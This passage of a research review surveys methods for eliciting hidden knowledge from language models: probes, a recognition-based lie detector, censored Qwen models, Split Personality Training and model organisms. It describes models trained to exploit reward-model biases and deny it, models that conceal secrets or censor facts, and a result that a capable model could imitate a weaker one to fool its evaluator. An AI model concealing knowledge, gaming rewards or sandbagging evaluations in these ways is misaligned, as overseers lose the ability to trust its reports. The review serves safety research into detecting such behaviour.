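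They trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. With Alice, the model's answer matches the truth, which is the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu later described. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still followed the truth when the name changed to Bob. In later layers, some followed Bob's answers instead. Jayabahu's probes, which reversed almost completely, read the final layer, so the two results are reasonably consistent.

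The hardest test, which resembles the SmartVault problem, trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a poor probe and a good one each method recovered:

share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, 0.53 on average, is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers. The ceiling, 0.87, is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's questions. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%. CCS, which needs no labels, recovered 54% when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions. A method without labels can in principle use questions that nobody can answer, but including them made CCS worse here.

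It isn't clear that these models were concealing anything, though. In at least four of the 12 sets, the question has the form "Does Bob think that…?", so a model that gives Bob's mistaken opinion has answered correctly. Those results show that the truth stays readable while a model reports somebody else's belief, which is not quite the same as lying.

Researchers later trained models to withhold information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by reading its internal states.

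*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several false ones and looks for signs of recognition. The adapted test shows a model several possible answers and uses its internal states to identify which one it recognizes as correct. Across eight models, its accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.87, where guessing would give 0.25. For questions whose answers the models didn't know, it was between 0.28 and 0.40. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer but fell to the level of unknown questions after further training had removed the knowledge, so the test can help distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge.

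### Censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that Chinese developers had already trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but are sometimes right, which suggests that they have the information.

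The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and had Qwen3-32B answer each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers and used 90 of them for the final test. GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, supplied more than 1,500 facts for the answer key, and another model checked them. GPT-4.1-mini also took the test, to show roughly how well a model could do without censorship.

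Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking improved the most. Over ten answers to each question, it gave 26% of the facts before further training on honest answers to unrelated questions, and 73% after. The new training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must have had this information already. Training on ordinary conversations also made its answers more truthful, so some of the gain probably came from weakening the censorship rather than from teaching honesty. The facts still missing may be hidden, or Qwen may never have learned them, since the answer key came from a different model.

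Methods that changed only the prompt also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed every false answer.

Casademunt and colleagues tested whether the Qwen3 models could recognize their own false answers. The models did best when the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, and came close to the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini. Asking a model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate worked less well, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes took less compute than presenting the answer as another model's work. They were nearly as accurate for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking but less accurate for Qwen3-32B. All these scores leave out partly right answers, which would have been harder to classify.

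The first method works rather like the puppet in the children's task, because these models corrected an answer more easily when it didn't seem to be their own.

### Split Personality Training

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, gave a model a second personality that reviews the model's answers honestly. This reviewer is a small set of extra weights that the researchers switch on only after the model has answered, so they can't affect the answer. Each review ends in "pass" or "fail".

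To make training examples, the researchers gave a model the same task with a neutral instruction and with one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews with access to both versions, so it had more information about each answer than someone who had read only the answer.

The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned in training about fictional biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. The model exploited these biases and was also trained never to admit doing so. Half of the answers in the test showed one of the biases.

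| Reviewer | Biased answers it failed | Clean answers it passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model with the habit, before the new training | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the habit, after the new training | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The comparable baseline for Dietz and colleagues' 96% is the 50% in the first row, not the figure near 0% that they use. Ordinary Llama is a better comparison. If "fail" counts as a yes, its d' is about 2.0 and its criterion about +1.1, a strong bias towards passing answers. The trained reviewer's d' is about 3.5, with almost no bias. With a better cut-off, ordinary Llama would average about 84%, so the cut-off could explain half of the difference between it and the trained reviewer.

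The written reviews are stronger evidence. Many named the fictional bias behind an answer, which an outsider couldn't have known. The reviewer can evidently report what the model learned in training. But its reviews may not show why the model wrote a particular answer, because the reviewer could be comparing the finished text with the biases it learned about. It would be useful to compare its reviews with those of an outside model given a list of the biases.

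Dietz and colleagues tried to measure self-knowledge separately by pairing answers with the wrong instructions. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma model that had learned to review its own answers, and by 4.5 points for one that had learned to review Qwen's. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge, but the estimate is rough because the two models also judged different answers.

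In a separate test on Qwen3-14B, the reviewer was right 93.9% of the time and a probe 88.2%. On kinds of fault that were new to both, they were right 90.6% and 81.0% of the time. The reviewer did badly at spotting invented statistics unless it had trained on them, possibly because the model doesn't register an invented number as false, in which case there is no hidden knowledge to find.

### How a model differs from a child as a subject

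The controls in children's tests remove accidental barriers, such as a confusing question or a habit of saying yes. They do little against a subject who works out what the examiner is looking for and avoids showing it. If children show that they know Principle C by saying the puppet is wrong, a child who wanted to seem ignorant would only have to say the puppet is right.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a model can make every distinction its evaluator makes, it can imitate a less capable model so well that the evaluator can't tell them apart. The evaluator then needs either a mistake in the imitation or evidence that the model doesn't control. Even a mistake would show only that the two models differ, not that one is hiding something.

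Internal states may provide such evidence, although training could change those too. Researchers can also reset a model and repeat a trial thousands of times, whereas a child can hear a story for the first time only once. But thousands of replies from one model are still evidence about one subject. Hao and colleagues, for example, collected 45,000 lists from only three models.

Unlike a child, a model may have read about the test. Crain and Thornton's stories are in print, and a model that has learned from discussions of them could give the right answers without applying Principle C. A model may also recognize that it is being tested.

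*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can track what a character believes, and guards against memorized answers. In the test's stories, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. The researchers searched the public training data of two models, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and found none of the test's 12 scenarios. Each scenario also has 16 versions, which vary details such as whether the first character sees the move, so a memorized answer would be right for some versions and wrong for others.

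The jumping contest could work the same way if it also included the version in which RoboCop picks the Troll. Changing only the names might not help, because a model could still recognize the plot.

### Does trained concealment resemble the real thing?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish strategic deception from a trained reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens the door. It may have no idea what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may have learned a similar reflex, and so may the quirky models. A method that detects such reflexes could miss a model that deceives people to achieve a goal. To tell the two apart, researchers can change what the person the model is talking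 to seems to believe and see whether the model's behavior changes too.

The way researchers train a model also affects how easily they can find its hidden habits. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. Although they adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often, methods that read internal states found the habits much more easily in some models than in others. The habits were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural habit would develop. They were generally harder still to find when a model had learned them by copying another model's answers.

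Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap. Three tools for reading a model's internal states had helped other researchers find implanted behaviors, but didn't help predict how changes to a prompt would affect natural behaviors. An implanted behavior can show up as an idea that isn't in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behavior is often in the prompt. The comparison isn't exact, because predicting the effect of a change is also a different task from finding a hidden behavior.

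One reply is to make the trained models more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a model shows the intended behavior, keeps its general abilities and otherwise writes and processes text normally. The four earlier studies it reviews all measured the behavior, but only one fully reported whether the model had kept its knowledge.

The censored models are another reply, because nobody made them for research. But their developers trained them to censor, so they don't show what concealment would look like if it arose on its own. Their false answers could also be reflexes.

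Artificial models are still useful for ruling methods out. If narrow training makes a secret unusually easy to find, a method that can't find it probably won't find a better-hidden one. Since results vary so much with training, researchers should test each method on several models trained in different ways, and report its worst result as well as its average.
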